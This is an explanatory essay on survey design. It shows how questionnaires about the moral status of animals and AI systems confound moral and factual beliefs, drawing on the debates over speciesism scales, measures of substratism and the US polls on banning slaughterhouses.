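# Measuring attitudes to the moral status of animals and AI: how surveys separate moral beliefs from factual ones

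## How moral and factual beliefs get mixed in one answer

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure how far people think that animals, and more recently AI systems, deserve moral concern. Herzog, Betchart and Pittman (1991) produced an early one for animals, the *Animal Attitude Scale*. Since 2021 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has asked US adults comparable questions about AI in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey.

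Questionnaires about animals and about AI share a problem called the normative-empirical confound. Whether someone objects to an experiment on rabbits, or to deleting a chatbot, depends partly on what she thinks matters morally and partly on what she believes is true, such as whether the rabbit feels pain, whether the experiment works, or whether the chatbot can feel anything. A researcher who has only her answer cannot tell which of these beliefs produced it.

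### Moral status, sentience and two kinds of belief

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others must take its interests into account. Philosophers also call such a being a moral patient. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to spare it pain for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat humans, but that reason doesn't give animals moral status. A respondent who objects to kicking a robot may be reasoning like Kant, or may be thinking of the owner's property. *Moral Status* explains that paintings and cars have no moral status because they have no interests to promote or set back.

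Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as pleasure and suffering (Pauketat, 2021, *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*). It differs from intelligence, since a chess program can play superbly and, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, reviewed 294 works and found that scholars who defend a criterion for moral consideration most often choose sentience or consciousness, though some prefer autonomy, rationality or dignity.

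The public agrees less than scholars do about which capacities matter for moral consideration. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined moral consideration as mattering for one's own sake and asked 767 members of the public how much various capacities contribute to deserving it. On a five-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal", 39% said that experiences that feel good or bad contribute a great deal, and 10% said not at all. For intelligence, 25% said a great deal.

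Those ratings express moral beliefs. A moral belief is about what matters or what people ought to do, given the facts, such as the belief that a pig's pain counts as much as an equal pain in a dog. A factual belief is about how things are, such as the belief that pigs can suffer, that a language model cannot, or that a certain laboratory test predicts skin damage in humans. Researchers call these "normative" and "empirical" beliefs. A belief can be factual even if it is false or can't currently be checked. For example, whether any AI system feels anything is a factual question that moral conviction can't settle, even though nobody can yet answer it.

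Speciesism and substratism are both moral beliefs. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) defines speciesism as giving individuals different moral worth because of their species alone, though writers disagree over what the word should cover. Someone who ranks pigs below dogs because she believes that pigs feel less is relying on a factual belief, which Caviola and colleagues think is mistaken, and correcting it might lead her to rank the two equally. If she accepts that the two animals feel alike and still ranks the pig lower, she is speciesist in the strict sense.

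Substratism, the counterpart of speciesism for machines, means giving AI systems less moral worth because they consist of non-biological material, which the preprint *Substratism* describes as "silicon and wires rather than flesh and blood". Moral and factual beliefs are easy to confuse here. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports six experiments in which people treated even perfectly human-like robots differently from humans, because they believed that something that isn't a biological organism lacks consciousness and a soul. The paper treats this as a form of speciesism, but by the definition above, that label is premature. A participant who thinks that silicon cannot support consciousness holds a factual belief, perhaps a wrong one. The material itself counts against the robot only if she would still value it less after accepting that it is conscious.

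### Items, scales and scores

Most of the questionnaires consist of agreement items, which are statements that respondents rate, for instance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A scale is a set of these items whose answers researchers combine into one score. They first reverse the answers to items where agreement indicates the opposite attitude. Researchers take the score to reflect a latent trait, an attitude that nobody observes directly and that is supposed to explain why a person's answers to different items tend to be consistent.

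Researchers judge a scale by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is consistency. Caviola and colleagues, for example, gave their speciesism items to people again after four weeks to see whether the scores held steady. They also computed Cronbach's alpha, a figure that normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises as answers to the items vary together; theirs was .81. For a scale of *k* items,

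alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

A score is valid if it reflects the trait the researcher means to measure. Cronbach's alpha doesn't test this, because it measures how much answers vary together, whatever the reason.

### The cosmetics-research item

Wuensch, Jenkins and Poteat (2002), in *Misanthropy, Idealism, and Attitudes Toward Animals*, gave 154 college students 28 items on animal rights and animal research to find out whether people who dislike humans are more likely to side with animals. East Carolina University's *The Animal Rights Scale* lists all 28 items and the scoring rules. Respondents answer each item from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and a high average indicates support for animal rights. Item 25 reads: "Most cosmetics research done on animals is unnecessary and invalid."

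A respondent may believe that cosmetics tests on rabbits give sound results but are morally wrong. If she answers the statement as written, she disagrees, which is scored as a lack of support for animal rights. If she agrees in order to express her moral objection, she asserts something she believes to be false. Caviola and colleagues make this criticism and add the reverse case, in which a person who sees nothing wrong with using animals, but thinks the tests are scientifically useless, agrees and is scored as supporting animal rights. Neither respondent can express both beliefs accurately in one answer. The word "unnecessary" adds further ambiguity, since someone may think the tests are valid but unnecessary because there are already enough cosmetics.

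Four more of the 28 items have the same flaw. Two make the same claim about medical and psychological research, a third states that there are "plenty of viable alternatives" to using animals, and a fourth that animal research has little bearing on human problems. Suppose that the outraged respondent strongly disagrees with all five flawed items, because she thinks the science is good, and gives the most pro-animal answer to the other 23. Her average is then 4.29 instead of 5. Although she wants every experiment stopped, her average on the 14-item subscale for attitudes to animal research, which contains all five, is 3.57, not far above the midpoint.

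The factual items are also central to that subscale. Factor analysis is a statistical method that groups items by how strongly their answers vary together. In a factor analysis of the 2002 data, the statement that medical research is unnecessary and invalid was the item most closely tied to the research factor, with a loading of .79. "Animal research cannot be justified and should be stopped", a much plainer statement of the moral view, came second at .68.

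None of this shows up in the reliability figures. Alpha for the 28 items is .91, which most researchers would call excellent, but a long scale reaches such a value easily. If all items have equal variance, 28 of them give an alpha of .91 when the average correlation between pairs is only about .27. Mixing the two beliefs may even raise alpha, because people who condemn animal research probably also tend to think it useless. The item does little damage for people who hold both beliefs, since both lead to the same answer, but it goes wrong for people who hold only one, and researchers need those people to tell values from views about science.

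The Animal Attitude Scale uses the same construction in an item stating that testing cosmetics and household products on animals "is unnecessary and should be stopped". This item does include an explicit moral demand, but it also makes the factual claim that the testing is unnecessary, and respondents can give only one answer to both.

### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how much the confound can hide. Let *p* be the probability that a respondent gives to a being's sentience, and let *w* be the moral weight, from 0 to 1, that she would give the being if it were sentient. Suppose that the concern she expresses is the product:

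concern expressed = *p* × *w*

Ana doubts that a certain AI system is sentient but thinks a sentient machine would matter almost as much as a person. Ben is nearly sure the system is sentient but thinks its sentience matters very little morally.

| Respondent | *p* | *w* | Concern expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Ana, after new evidence raises her *p* | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
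| Ben, now certain of sentience | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A questionnaire that records only the last column gives Ana and Ben the same result, although their moral views are close to opposite. If new evidence raises Ana's *p* to 0.5, her answer rises fivefold with no change in her values, and a researcher comparing her two answers might well report that her moral circle had expanded. Ben's answer would barely change even if he became completely certain.

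The formula is only an illustration, and real respondents might not multiply. Some may show no concern until they think sentience is more likely than not, and full concern after that. Others may hold that even a small chance of suffering calls for caution. For someone who bases moral status on rationality or dignity, *p* would be the probability of that property instead. Questions about a practice, such as circuses or cosmetics testing, also depend on factual beliefs about how keepers treat the animals or what the tests achieve. Any of these would change the numbers, but one answer would still depend on at least two unknowns.

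*p* and *w* may not be independent, which is a more serious complication. Caviola and colleagues review studies in which people judged animals they class as food, such as pigs and cows, to be less capable of suffering than cats, dogs and horses. People were also more likely to play down an animal's mind if they had just eaten meat or expected to eat it soon. In these cases, people's habits or wishes seem to shape their factual beliefs. Ben's *p* might fall below 0.9 if a high *p* became inconvenient for him. A low *p* on a questionnaire can therefore be partly a result of low concern, and a researcher who treats it as a simple factual error will overestimate the effect of giving people information.

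### Why it matters which belief is at work

Evidence can correct a factual belief, so research on AI sentience could change Ana's answer. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) is, by its own description, a first attempt to assess the evidence for consciousness in AI systems systematically, and work of that kind could move her a long way in either direction. It would have almost no effect on Ben, who already thinks AI sentience is likely. Changing his moral belief calls for an argument that gives him a reason to care, perhaps the comparison with racism and sexism that critics of speciesism draw. If the argument raised his *w* from 0.1 to 0.9, his answer would go from 0.09 to 0.81.

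Answers about wild animals can also mix moral and factual beliefs. A person may oppose helping starving deer because she does not care about them, because she thinks life in nature is mostly pleasant, or because she expects the help to fail. Sleegers, Moss and colleagues built separate subscales for caring, for idyllic views of nature and for the belief that intervention is ineffective in *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes*. Figures on starvation and disease are directly relevant to whether life in nature is pleasant, but they would not by themselves make an indifferent person care.

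Factual beliefs about mammals are comparatively settled. Pauketat notes that people recognise that animals such as elephants and dolphins think and feel, whereas they tend to credit artificial entities with memory and problem-solving but not with emotions. In the model, if everyone's *w* is 0.5 and *p* ranges only from 0.8 to 1, the answer can vary only from 0.40 to 0.50. If *p* ranges from 0 to 1, the answer can vary from 0 to 0.50. The studies of food animals suggest that *p* varies even for mammals, particularly when the question is how much an animal suffers.

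Beliefs about whether AI can be sentient vary very widely. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports answers that 1,099 US adults gave in late 2024. When asked whether sentient AIs exist now, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. When asked whether sentient AIs are possible at all, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure. A second sample, recruited through the online platform Prolific, expressed less moral concern for AI (an average of 2.51 on the survey's index, against 2.94). This sample also attributed less mind to AI, and only 11% thought that sentient AIs already exist, so part of the gap in moral concern may come from a disagreement about the facts rather than from less compassion towards machines.

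The same doubt applies to changes over time. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which reports the AIMS waves of 2021 and 2023, found that moral concern for AI and the tendency to see minds in AI both rose between those years. The greater tendency to see minds in AI might explain some of the rise in moral concern, or both increases might have a common cause.

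## Deciding what the questionnaire should measure

Whether factual beliefs should influence the answers to a questionnaire depends on what it is meant to measure. Suppose a campaign group wants to know how many people would vote to ban animals from circuses. The answers should reflect all the beliefs that would affect people's votes, including how well they think trainers treat elephants. A psychologist who wants to know whether the same voters give elephants less moral worth because of their species has to keep beliefs about trainers out of the score. Psychologists call the attitude or trait that a questionnaire should measure its construct. The designer has to choose the construct first, because that choice determines which influences on the answers are confounds.

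### The 2026 dispute over speciesism

Psychologists argued about this choice in 2026 in the journal *Psychology of Human-Animal Intergroup Relations*. That February, in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, Schenk, Agranov and colleagues wrote that their field uses "speciesism" as an umbrella term for several attitudes, among them moral concern for animals, approval of exploitation and belief in human supremacy. They warn of a jingle fallacy, the mistake of treating different constructs as the same because they share a name. If one study found that a film reduces speciesism and another found that it doesn't, the results might not conflict, because the researchers might have measured different attitudes.

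Studies differ in their target, the animals that respondents evaluate. Some researchers ask about animals in general and others about one or two species, usually pets or farm animals, so the findings may not hold for rats or octopuses. Studies also differ in their frame of reference, which is what respondents compare the target with. Most compare animals with humans, while research on "pet speciesism" compares pets with other animals. Someone who values dogs, pigs and rats equally, but less than humans, looks speciesist when animals are compared with humans and unbiased when they are compared with each other. Researchers also measure different types of discrimination. Some measure how much moral worth people give an animal, and others measure support for practices that harm it.

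The moral worth people assign to a being may not match the practices they support. Many people care about animals and eat them anyway, which psychologists call the meat paradox. Others rank humans above animals but still oppose exploiting animals. Schenk and colleagues cite Banach and Stel (2024) to show that some interventions reduce harmful actions without changing speciesist views.

That evidence is the best argument for the broad instrument Schenk and colleagues propose, which would cover many species and both kinds of judgement. Researchers who measured only moral worth would find that such an intervention had no effect, although people were harming fewer animals. If they measured only support for practices instead, they might wrongly conclude that it had changed people's moral views. Schenk and colleagues leave open whether all these attitudes are dimensions of one construct, a question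 for future studies.

In *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism: Getting Back to Singer's Equality Principle*, Piazza (2026) replied in August that psychologists should narrow the term instead. He regards its broad use as concept creep, the gradual stretching of a term, and wants to return to the definition of Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularised it. That definition rests on the principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives equal interests equal weight, whoever has them. If a blow would cause a horse and a person the same amount of pain, their pain counts equally, and someone who gives the horse's pain less weight because of its species is speciesist. The principle allows different treatment when interests differ, so denying a horse a vote doesn't wrong it, because it has no interest in voting. A respondent who favours the person over the horse only because she thinks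 horses feel less pain isn't speciesist by this definition.

Piazza compares this definition with the most widely used measure, the Speciesism Scale of Caviola and colleagues. By his count, five of its six items, such as "It is morally acceptable to keep animals in circuses for human entertainment," measure approval of exploitation. Only the remaining item, "Morally, animals always count for less than humans," expresses a judgement about equality, and even then he has to assume that "always" includes cases where the interests are equal. Caviola and colleagues themselves define speciesism in terms of moral worth, so most of their items don't directly measure speciesism as they define it.

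The mismatch matters most to researchers who study causes. They want to know how far speciesism explains support for exploiting animals, and they can't find out if the speciesism score already contains that support. Imagine a scale with five exploitation items and one equality item, and a separate questionnaire with five other exploitation items. Every item has a variance of 1, every exploitation item correlates at .4 with every other, and the equality item correlates with none of them. The six-item score then has a variance of 14, the other questionnaire has a variance of 13, and their covariance is 25 × .4 = 10, so

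correlation = 10 / √(14 × 13) ≈ .74.

In this example, beliefs about equality have no connection with support for exploitation. A researcher who treated the six-item score as a measure of speciesism would nevertheless report that prejudice strongly predicts that support.

Piazza's count is open to some dispute. Anyone who gives animals' interests equal weight would find it hard to accept one of his five exploitation items, "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to", so agreement is some evidence that a respondent rejects equality. Disagreement is much weaker evidence that a respondent accepts it, since a farmer who opposes cruelty but puts human interests first would also disagree.

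Some of the items Piazza prefers also fail to specify whether the interests being compared are equal. One, from Dhont and Hodson's Human Supremacy Beliefs Scale, states that an animal's life is not equal in value to a human's. A respondent may agree because she thinks humans lose more by dying, such as their plans for the future. She is then comparing unequal interests, which the principle of equal consideration of interests allows. Piazza's own suggested item about killing whales and sharks has the same problem. Experiments come closer to Singer's definition. Piazza cites 2022 work in which Caviola and others varied the mental capacities of the humans and chimpanzees whom participants could save, and people often still favoured the humans.

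A designer can draw on both proposals by measuring moral worth and support for practices in the same study and scoring them separately. Averaging the two scores would hide the difference between them. On a seven-point scale, a person who scores 6 for unequal worth and 2 for support of exploitation averages 4, and so does a person with the scores reversed. Piazza's narrow definition is better for a study of what causes exploitation, because it keeps the supposed cause out of the measure of the effect. The broader approach of Schenk and colleagues suits research on which animals people neglect, and in what ways.

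### Three constructs for AI

A designer who asks about the moral status of AI might want to measure bias against non-biological material, concern for current AI systems, or concern for sentient AI if it existed.

Substratism, a bias against non-biological material, is the closest counterpart to speciesism in Singer's sense. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) measured it with six items in an analysis of 283 US participants. One item, "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", is the equality item of the Speciesism Scale with "artificial beings" in place of "animals". Substratism was among the strongest predictors of moral consideration for AI, but Piazza's worry about overlap applies to it too. Someone who says that artificial beings always count for less has already told the researchers much of what they wanted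 to predict, such as whether she thinks considerations of fairness apply to them.

The item also can't show that people object to the material itself. Pauketat and Anthis defined artificial beings as intelligent entities built by humans, so a respondent may rank them lower because humans built them or because she thinks they feel nothing. To isolate the effect of the material, a designer would need to compare beings that differ only in material.

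A survey meant to predict how users will treat the chatbots they already have should measure concern for AI systems as they are now. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) asked how morally wrong it would be to harm a given entity and how much moral concern it deserves, both on a scale from 0 to 100, and asked separately how much it can experience pain and pleasure. Beliefs about sentience are not confounds here, because they help produce the concern people have today, but asking about them separately lets researchers estimate how closely those beliefs are connected to concern.

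Items about current systems have to specify that they mean current systems. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports AIMS items on AI in general, but respondents had read that such entities "may exist now or in the future", so the answers don't isolate attitudes to current systems. This matters because when participants in Pauketat and Anthis's survey rated current and future AIs separately, they credited future AIs with more emotional capacity and placed more value on those AIs' feelings.

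Answers also depend on the kind of AI. When Anthis and colleagues asked how much moral concern people should show for 11 kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, the averages ranged from 2.46 for video game characters to 3.43 for exact digital copies of human brains. A study can also describe one system and then ask about AI more broadly. In an experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), participants read about an invented assistant called Corion and then rated statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". Their ratings may reflect their views of Corion, AI in general, or both.

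Concern for sentient AI, if it existed, is another distinct construct, which the AIMS survey includes items to measure. In 2023, 71.1% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, while 55.7% of a separate sample agreed that all AIs do. Similarly, 65.1% agreed that physically damaging sentient AIs without their consent is wrong, compared with 46.2% for all AIs. Support for campaigns against AI exploitation hardly differed, at 55.8% for sentient AIs and 53.0% for all AIs. On the first two statements, Anthis and colleagues would have drawn quite different conclusions about concern for AI depending on which wording they used.

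People can support treating a being well without believing it has moral status, even when they accept that it is sentient. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, respondents considered an AI that they were confident had subjective experience. They agreed more than they disagreed that it deserved protections such as respect and legal protection, but they were largely divided on whether anyone should protect its welfare for its own sake. A questionnaire meant to measure moral status therefore needs an item about protecting a being's welfare for its own sake.

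*Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots* (Banks and Bowman, 2023) presents a scale that mixes these constructs. Its 18 items fall into six groups based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) lists all the items. Respondents rate statements about "this robot", so a researcher could use the scale for a robot that exists now. But none of the items mentions pain or suffering, and some have little to do with whether the robot matters for its own sake. A person may think that a robot should be "obeyed" or "admired for its skills" much as she follows a satnav or admires a chess program.

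The scale is broad because Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, had found that people imagine robots benefiting or suffering at human hands in many ways, from damage to their bodies to veneration as gods. It is useful for describing that whole range, but its total score is a poor measure of moral status. The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale of Mays, Cummings and Katz (2024), which the database describes in *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* (2025), measures yet another construct. People can support rights for something, such as legal rights for a company, without thinking that it matters for its own sake.

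### When moral status depends on relationships

Asking separate questions about facts and values fits the view that a being's moral status depends on its properties, such as sentience. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject that view. Coeckelbergh proposed a "social-relational" justification of moral consideration in 2010. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), Gunkel denies that moral status rests on any property, including sentience, and instead describes a way of responding to others and taking responsibility for them. On a relational account, people can have obligations to a robot without first establishing what it can feel.

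A man who has kept a robot dog for ten years may be certain that it feels nothing and still think he would wrong it by throwing it away. Under the model *p* × *w*, his concern should be 0 because his *p* for sentience is 0, so a researcher who relied on the model would have to treat his answer as a mistake. Asking him to suppose that the dog can suffer wouldn't help, because his concern doesn't depend on whether it can. A questionnaire that measures factual beliefs first and then moral value therefore builds in one theory of moral status and makes people who hold another look confused.

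Designers can meet much of this objection by listing relationships as a possible reason. After asking whether it would be wrong to discard the dog, they can ask why, offering as reasons its possible feelings, the owner's long companionship with it, the waste, and the effect on the owner's character. They should also ask whether the owner would be wronging the dog itself, because a respondent can object only out of concern for the owner's grief.

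Several researchers already measure relationships with AI. Anthis and colleagues measured both social connection to and moral concern for the same 11 kinds of AI. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), participants rated statements such as "I would accept the robot as a buddy" and answered open questions about their moral reasoning. Open questions are valuable because respondents can give reasons that the designer didn't think of. Hurley (2021) tested a questionnaire in interviews for an undergraduate thesis, *An Assessment Tool for the Public Opinion of the Moral Status of Artificial Intelligence*, and found that participants talked about duty and usefulness as well as what AI can do.

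A list of reasons still treats the relationship as one more fact to which the respondent attaches a value, as a defender of the relational view could object. But a survey only has to describe how people reason, so the man can report that his years with the dog matter without anyone having to decide whether he is right.

A relationship may change the factual belief itself, which is harder to deal with. Someone who grows fond of a robot may start to see feelings in it, just as people who have eaten meat tend to play down an animal's mind. Designers can at least avoid always asking the factual questions first. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* randomized the order of its question blocks, including those on forecasts and on moral consequences. This spreads any order effect across respondents, but it can't show which belief a respondent formed first.

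Questions about sentience alone would also miss respondents who base moral status on another property, such as rationality. Ladak, who thinks sentient AIs should have moral standing, points out that future AIs may be very cognitively sophisticated but have no positive or negative experiences. *Artificial Persons* is entirely about AI systems that are assumed to have no experience.

### A form to fill in before writing items

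The form below has four lines. The example is for substratism and compares two minds that differ only in their material and whatever follows from it.

| Line | What to write | Example: substratism |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The beings that respondents will judge, and whether they exist now | An exact digital copy of one person's brain, at some future date |
| Comparison | The beings to compare them with, or "none" | The person whose brain it copies |
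| Kind of judgement | Moral worth, support for a practice, or support for a law | Whether equal suffering counts equally in both |
| Facts to be held apart | Beliefs and relationships that could change the answer without any change in the construct | Whether the copy is conscious, how much it suffers, whether a backup exists, who made or owns it, and whether the respondent feels close to either |

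A survey on concern for today's chatbots could use "none" as the comparison, and the designer would record beliefs about consciousness only to help explain the scores.

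## Choosing between abstract principles and concrete practices

Survey designers have to choose how general to make their items. An abstract item states a moral principle without naming a practice, while a concrete item is about a practice, such as hunting or medical research. Caviola and colleagues included both kinds in the 27 candidate items for their Speciesism Scale and kept both in the finished scale. One abstract candidate stated that some beings matter more morally "just because they belong to a certain species", and one concrete candidate stated that it is acceptable to raise cattle and pigs for people to eat.

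### The case for each kind of item

Caviola and colleagues see two advantages in concrete items. Laypeople may find them easier to understand than philosophical statements. Concrete items can also expose inconsistency, because people's attitudes are often self-serving. For example, someone might agree that "species membership is not a morally relevant criterion" but disagree that "animals should not be hunted for sport". A researcher who used only the first statement would classify that person as unprejudiced.

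The drawback of concrete items is that the answers also depend on factual beliefs. Caviola and colleagues give the example of circuses. How acceptable someone finds a circus with animals depends partly on how much she thinks the animals suffer, and people's experiences of circuses differ. Suppose two sisters both think it is wrong to make an animal suffer for entertainment. One once saw a trainer beat an elephant, and the other knows only a small family circus with calm, healthy horses. On a seven-point item about whether circuses are acceptable, the first might answer 1 and the second 5, although their moral beliefs are the same.

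Answers to concrete items can also depend on moral beliefs that have nothing to do with species. Caviola and colleagues compare two people who reject speciesism. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, might accept a medical experiment on animals if it led to a drug that saved many lives, and she would accept the same experiment on humans. A deontologist, who thinks some actions are wrong whatever their results, would reject both experiments. They disagree about the animal experiment even though neither values animals less than humans. Caviola and colleagues therefore looked for practices that most consequentialists and deontologists would judge the same way. Circuses suit this purpose better than medical research, because a consequentialist has much less to weigh against the suffering when the benefit is entertainment.

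Abstract items avoid disputes about trainers and laboratories, but a respondent can endorse kindness to animals without giving anything up or even thinking about what it would require. Someone who reads "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" might also think of a particular animal, such as her dog, a battery hen or a mosquito, and she has different beliefs about what each of them feels. Those factual beliefs then influence her answer, and the researcher doesn't know which animal she had in mind.

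Schenk and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers to prefer principles. They would replace "It is morally wrong to use animals in laboratories" with "It is morally wrong to let animals suffer for human gain". The replacement removes one factual question, whether the animals suffer, by presupposing that they do. A respondent who thinks laboratory animals live comfortably could disagree with the original item without being indifferent to suffering.

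The replacement item is still ambiguous. "Human gain" could mean a new lipstick or a malaria vaccine, and respondents have to guess how much suffering is involved. A consequentialist who values animals as highly as humans might also disagree with the item, because she would let either suffer for a large enough benefit. Items on medical experiments have the same weakness. A designer who wants to measure speciesism could instead ask whether it is acceptable to make animals suffer for a benefit that wouldn't justify making humans suffer as much. That question is closer to the principle of equal consideration of interests, but it is harder to read, and concrete items were used partly because they are easy to read.

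### The slaughterhouse polls

A series of US polls shows how much the wording of a question can change answers about a practice. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reported a Sentience Institute survey of 1,094 adults, balanced to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity and income. Of those who expressed an opinion, 47.4% agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", 48.9% supported a ban on factory farming, and 32.5% supported a ban on all animal farming. Anthis had registered his predictions in advance, and support for the slaughterhouse ban exceeded the top of his predicted range, 42%.

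Researchers got similar results when they asked the same questions again. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found 49.1% support for a slaughterhouse ban among 1,532 adults in 2021. But repeating a question can show only that people answer it consistently, not what they mean by the answer.

People who supported the ban may not have meant to abolish meat. In the 2017 survey, 97.5% of those with an opinion agreed that "whether to eat animals or be vegetarian is a personal choice" and that nobody has the right to tell them which to do. If everyone had answered both items, at least 97.5 + 47.4 − 100 = 44.9% would have agreed with both, which is about 95% of the 47.4% who supported the ban. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, pointed out this tension but also noted that the statement about personal choice combines two claims. A respondent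 may resent advice about her diet without objecting to a law on how companies produce meat.

The personal-choice item is also an extreme case of a statement that is easy to agree with. Nearly everyone accepts it, so researchers can learn almost nothing from it about how respondents differ. If a researcher counts answers simply as agree or disagree, an item's variance is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share who agree. At 97.5% agreement, the variance is about .024, a tenth of the slaughterhouse item's.

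Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray, who ran a monthly food survey at Oklahoma State University, thought the slaughterhouse figure "seemed outrageous", because more than 90% of Americans regularly eat meat. They suspected that people hadn't understood the question, so they repeated the Sentience Institute's survey almost exactly. In their *Food Demand Survey* (2018) of at least 1,000 people, 47% again supported the ban. They then asked these supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where workers kill livestock for meat, and that without slaughterhouses they could not eat meat. Of the supporters, 27.1% said no. Counting all of them as opponents would reduce support to about 34%.

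That correction is rough. Some respondents probably said they had known because they didn't want to look foolish, which would make 34% too high. But some of those who hadn't known might have kept supporting the ban, and the correction assumes that none would.

Britton and Norwood (2022), in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, tested more directly how mentioning the consequences of a ban affects support for it. In an online survey with 2,354 usable responses, about half the respondents saw the original statement and the others saw "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat". The longer versions of this and two similar statements reduced agreement. Britton and Norwood attribute the fall to people learning what a ban would imply, but agreeing with the longer versions also means making a personal commitment. A respondent who favours a ban but expects to buy imported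 beef might reject the longer statement because she does not expect to stop eating meat.

Britton and Norwood also tested whether the order of the questions had inflated support. The Sentience Institute had asked about discomfort with the food industry and animals' ability to feel pain before it asked about bans, and respondents who had just expressed sympathy for animals might have felt hypocritical opposing a ban. Asking about people's ideals first raised agreement with the later statements only slightly, so order alone is unlikely to explain why nearly half of respondents supported a ban.

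Support fell much further when Neil Dullaghan and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities changed the whole format. For *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, they told respondents in 2022 that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal, and gave them a definition of slaughterhouses and an argument from each side. In a first survey of 700 people, 20.4% of those who simply answered supported the ban (95% confidence interval 11.0% to 34.7%), compared with 7.9% of those who also had to explain their reasons (4.3% to 14.0%). These intervals are wide, so the effect of asking for reasons is uncertain. In a second survey, all 2,698 respondents were asked for their reasons, and 15.7% supported the ban, 67.7% opposed it and 16.6% didn't know.

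The 15.7% should be compared with about 43%, the support in 2017 when people with no opinion are included in the total. Rethink Priorities suggests that respondents to the short statement may have tended to agree with whatever they read, given the answer that made them look good, or used the question to express dislike of the industry. The Sentience Institute's series has also included a reversed statement, "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses", according to Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026). A researcher who gave both statements to the same people could identify those who agree with anything, because they would agree with both.

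The arguments shown to respondents may have lowered the 15.7% figure, though, so it is not necessarily more accurate than the 43% figure. Rethink Priorities' argument against the ban included the claim that current practices are humane, a factual claim that might well change a respondent's mind. The argument in favour was mainly that killing animals is wrong, which gives little reason to support the ban to someone who minds suffering but not killing. In 2021 the Sentience Institute instead asked people to place themselves between an argument for reducing harm to humans and animals and an argument for keeping the meat that consumers are used to. Support for banning all animal farming averaged 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 6, above the midpoint.

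Rethink Priorities' format is more useful for predicting a referendum, because voters would hear from both sides before they voted. Even in a real vote, people can support the same measure for different reasons. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, backed a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city. The ban's backers didn't want one nearby and had no objection to slaughterhouses elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence of how much voters care about pigs.

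### Which details change the answer

Concrete wording doesn't always reduce support for animals. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* found that 82% to 85% of the US public opposed battery cages, gestation crates, cramped barns and the culling of chicks. These practices are standard in factory farming, yet polls find that only about half of Americans would ban factory farming. Naming a cage draws attention to the hen's treatment, whereas the wording "and will stop eating meat" draws attention to what the respondent would lose.

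Factual beliefs probably account for part of the difference. In Anthis's 2017 survey, 58.0% agreed that most farmed animals are treated well, so many respondents may regard cages and crates as abuses by a few farms rather than as normal practice. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* reports that people with more accurate knowledge of farming practices oppose them more strongly. But this is a correlation, and people who already dislike factory farming may read more about it.

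Political scientists have studied similar differences since James Prothro and Charles Grigg (1960) published *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*. They surveyed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. More than nine in ten accepted general principles such as the freedom of minorities to criticise the majority, but fewer than half would have let a Communist make a speech in their city in favour of Communism. The concrete item named a group that many respondents feared, which the principle had not brought to mind.

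Researchers on racial attitudes call the same pattern the principle-implementation gap. By the 1980s about nine in ten white Americans said that black and white children should attend the same schools, but well under half thought the federal government should make sure that they did, as Schuman, Steeh and colleagues (1997) document in *Racial Attitudes in America*. Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae (2017) review later research in *The Principle-Implementation Gap in Attitudes Toward Racial Equality*. Some scholars attribute the gap to prejudice that people no longer express openly, others to a sincere dislike of government intervention. The percentages fit both explanations, because either motive would lead someone to accept the principle and reject the policy.

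Support for banning a farming practice depends on views about the role of the state as well as about animals, so a libertarian who never eats meat might oppose a ban. A survey designer who wants to measure moral concern for animals should start by asking whether the practice is wrong, which is a separate question from whether the government should prohibit it.

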